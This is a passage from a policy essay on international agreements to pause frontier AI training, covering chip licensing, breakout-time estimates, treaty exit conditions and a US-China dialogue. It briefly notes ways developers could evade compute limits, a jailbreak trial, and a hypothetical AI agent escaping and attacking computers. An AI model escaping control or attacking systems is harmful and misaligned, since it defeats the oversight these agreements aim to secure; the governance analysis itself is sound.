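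Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips within about a year by updating their *firmware*, the software built into the hardware. But a well-funded developer could probably tamper with the firmware or forge a licence. The secure version needs several years of research. It would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor, which would also issue receipts showing how much computation went into a model.

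Even with secure chips, a developer could split one large training run into many small ones, each within its own limit. Regulators could try to prevent this by restricting how fast chips exchange data, but researchers at Google DeepMind have already trained models to a comparable standard with about a hundredth of the usual data exchange.

The size of each licence also determines how quickly a pause takes effect. If a licence covers a month of normal use, some chips could keep training for almost a month after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Weekly licences would make an emergency pause take effect much faster, but a fault at the regulator could then stop the whole industry within days.

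### Breakout time

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if cheating takes long enough. The limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran were meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice a violation and respond. This margin is called *breakout time*. For AI, it is the time a country or company would need to pass a forbidden level of capability after it stopped complying.

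A limit based on breakout time has to sit well below the level that is itself dangerous. How far below depends on how quickly a cheat could cover the distance, and a rough estimate is possible for the training run itself:

time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × useful calculations per chip per second)

Suppose a government has hidden 10,000 H100 chips, about the smallest site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find. On their optimistic assumptions about efficiency, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. Suppose also that a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's upper limit. The run then takes

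10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

If other governments took 60 days to find the site and 30 days to agree on a response, they would have less than four weeks to carry it out. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take more than three years. But a government that openly took over a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips could finish in about 12 days, and diplomats would have only that long to respond, even though inspectors would know at once.

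This estimate is weak in several ways:

- Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. If the answer is 10²⁵ FLOP, 116 days becomes 12. If it is 10²⁷, it becomes more than three years.
- Training methods keep improving. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the same 10,000 chips would need only about 13 days after two years.
- A real project would also need experiments, data and probably some failed runs, so it could take much longer than the final run.
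- Capable models can help to build their successors, which would shorten the work. Enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more uranium.

An AI agreement would therefore need a much larger margin than the calculation suggests, and somebody would have to recalculate it regularly. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping the chips may leave too little breakout time. Destroying them and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of today's AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. The Iran agreement also collapsed for largely political reasons, and a long breakout time does not prevent that kind of collapse.

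### Freezing everyone or letting others catch up

Negotiators would also have to decide at what level of capability each country stops. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A freeze would preserve that gap, so China would have a reason to refuse or to cheat.

The alternative is to let China continue until it reaches the American level. That might persuade it to sign, but more countries and companies would then be close to the forbidden level, so more of them could quickly break the limit. The public might also reasonably question whether anything had been paused while Chinese training continued for months.

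A third option is to set the ceiling below what the leader already has. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this with warships, requiring the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. For AI, it would mean withdrawing or deleting the models above the ceiling. This would lengthen breakout time for everyone who had such models, but the leader would give up the most.

Scher and colleagues combine these options. They set one low ceiling for all new training but let existing models keep running, so American companies would keep their better models for the time being. They still list the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks. For a pause of several weeks, a freeze seems clearly best. A developer that is seven months behind loses little by waiting six weeks, and working out how far each trailing developer may advance would probably take longer than the pause.

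### How a treaty would end

The draft sets no end date for its limits, which would last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting them but leave the details open. Examples include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single AI project under international monitoring.

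A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But it would have to spend that year removing or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Withdrawing would therefore not free it to train large models. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is may be reluctant to sign on those terms.

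Lennart Finke writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people who propose such agreements have concentrated on the restrictions and given little attention to how they would relax or end, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to any agreement. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, names specific conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mostly explain how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

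Existing treaties end in different ways. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had a 15-year term and could be extended five years at a time. The Washington Naval Treaty ran for about 14 years, after which any signatory could end it on two years' notice, and Japan gave that notice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but a country can leave on three months' notice because of "extraordinary events". Such withdrawal clauses can cause disputes. North Korea used one to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't accept that it has left.

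Scher and colleagues respond to the related objection that a halt of decades is too long. They say nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, so the agreement should allow for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier. Under international law, the parties to a treaty can also end it at any time if they all consent.

This reply is reasonable for a ban on something that countries don't want back, such as biological weapons. It is weaker for AI, because signatories would give up large economic gains and would expect to resume eventually. If every signatory must agree to end the limits, a country that benefits from them can keep them in place long after the danger has passed.

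### Finke's seven ways out

Finke compares the options by four criteria:

- *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have really been dealt with, even when companies or governments try to game it.
- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a country keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
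- *Precedent* is whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

He assumes that governments fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and believe the technology could bring large economic benefits. On that basis, he ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
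|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

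The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The high verifiability grade for an absence of incidents seems generous, because Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Somebody who wanted the limits to continue could also stage an incident. A year without incidents under the limits is weak evidence that there would be none the next year if the limits were lifted.

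Only "progress in preparedness" scores high on accuracy. It covers research into making AI safe as well as society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and job losses. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could judge, but governments might disagree with the experts about which risks matter. A more specific test could be whether anyone can break a model's safeguards. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours in total without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A condition like this would have to include how many people may attack the model and for how long, or a developer could pass by inviting too few.

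Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for the signatories' approval. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or terminate it. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened.

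The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries promised to do research. They agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke reverses this order, so that limits on AI would apply from the start and countries would later work out the conditions for relaxing them. This is sensible when nobody can yet write good conditions, and the five years might produce useful evidence about how safety research fares under the limits.

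The plan gives too much power to a country that wants the limits to end. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, that country can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could be enough to approve the conditions, which would help. The same rule should apply to approving the extension.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building started would be free of the limits by the time the data centre was ready. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice because their proposal uses that time to dismantle the departing country's chips. Four months is much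 easier to accept, but it is barely longer than the 116-day run in the breakout example. A country that had prepared carefully could leave legally and have a dangerous model about eight months after giving notice.

### The surge at the end of a pause

A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy because the date doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. The date also changes how developers behave, because those who are confident that nobody will renew the limits can spend the last months preparing to train as much as possible on the first day afterwards.

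A limit on the size of training runs would still let developers prepare for its expiry by improving their methods on small models, buying chips, building data centres and collecting data. They could also lobby governments against renewing it, since everyone would know when the decision was due.

To estimate the surge roughly, suppose better methods continue to make training three times as efficient each year and the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold every two years, the rate in one 2025 forecast. After a two-year pause that slowed neither trend, developers could train with 9 × 10, or 90, times the effective computation they had before. After a six-week pause, the figure would be only about 1.3 times. A real pause would slow both trends, because developers learn a lot from large runs and would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them, but the surge would still be far larger after two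 years than after six weeks.

Without a pause, developers might have made the same progress, but they would have made it in steps, releasing and testing models along the way. A surge skips those steps, so the first model after a long pause could be far more capable than any people have experience with.

There are two main ways to limit this. The agreement can also restrict preparations, as Scher and colleagues do with their controls on research and chip production, but that makes it more expensive to enforce and much more intrusive. Or the limit can rise gradually, which is how Finke imagines most relaxation working. If it tripled every three months, for example, the 90-fold increase would take a little over a year, and testers could examine each new generation of models before the next. I expect governments would find the gradual version easier to accept, since nobody has to police research,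 but monitors would have to stay at the data centres after the pause had officially ended.

### What would suit a pause of weeks

Many of these measures are too slow for an emergency. Under the MIRI draft, a country would need 120 days just to gather its chips, and both notice periods are longer than most emergency pauses would last. Other measures are unnecessary for a short pause. Six weeks of improvements in training methods would make training only about 14% more efficient, which hardly justifies a ban on research, and there is little reason to monitor chip factories for so short a time.

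Small hidden clusters also matter less in a short pause. In six weeks, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone could already download in 2025. A short pause could therefore focus on the largest data centres, which intelligence agencies probably already know about.

The parts worth borrowing are a register of those data centres, permission for inspectors to enter them within a day, and an agreed way to show that training has stopped. The simplest way is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm it. If the same chips also serve customers, inspectors could restrict the connections between them, because training usually needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Governments would have to settle all of this beforehand, including inspectors' visas, because negotiating them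 during the pause could take longer than the pause itself.

The 30-day emergency rule would also work well, with some changes. The head of the Technical Body should have to give both governments the evidence at the start, and neither government should be able to veto the first 30 days. An extension could still require both governments' approval, since an international pause is unlikely to last long if one of them wants to leave.

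### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have taken only a small step towards such limits. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

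In September, the two governments announced a way to communicate. They could use an incident channel to send an urgent warning, for example that an agent had escaped and was attacking computers in the other country. But a channel doesn't give either government the right to examine the other's evidence, and a dialogue doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible route from talks like these to a treaty. The governments would first make joint declarations and begin sharing information. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. The September announcement covers a small part of the second stage.

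A good next step would be for the American and Chinese governments to notify each other of large training runs, because each could check the notices against its own intelligence. When a developer in either country next stops work because of a danger, its government could also use the incident channel to tell the other what has stopped, when it stopped and what would allow it to restart.
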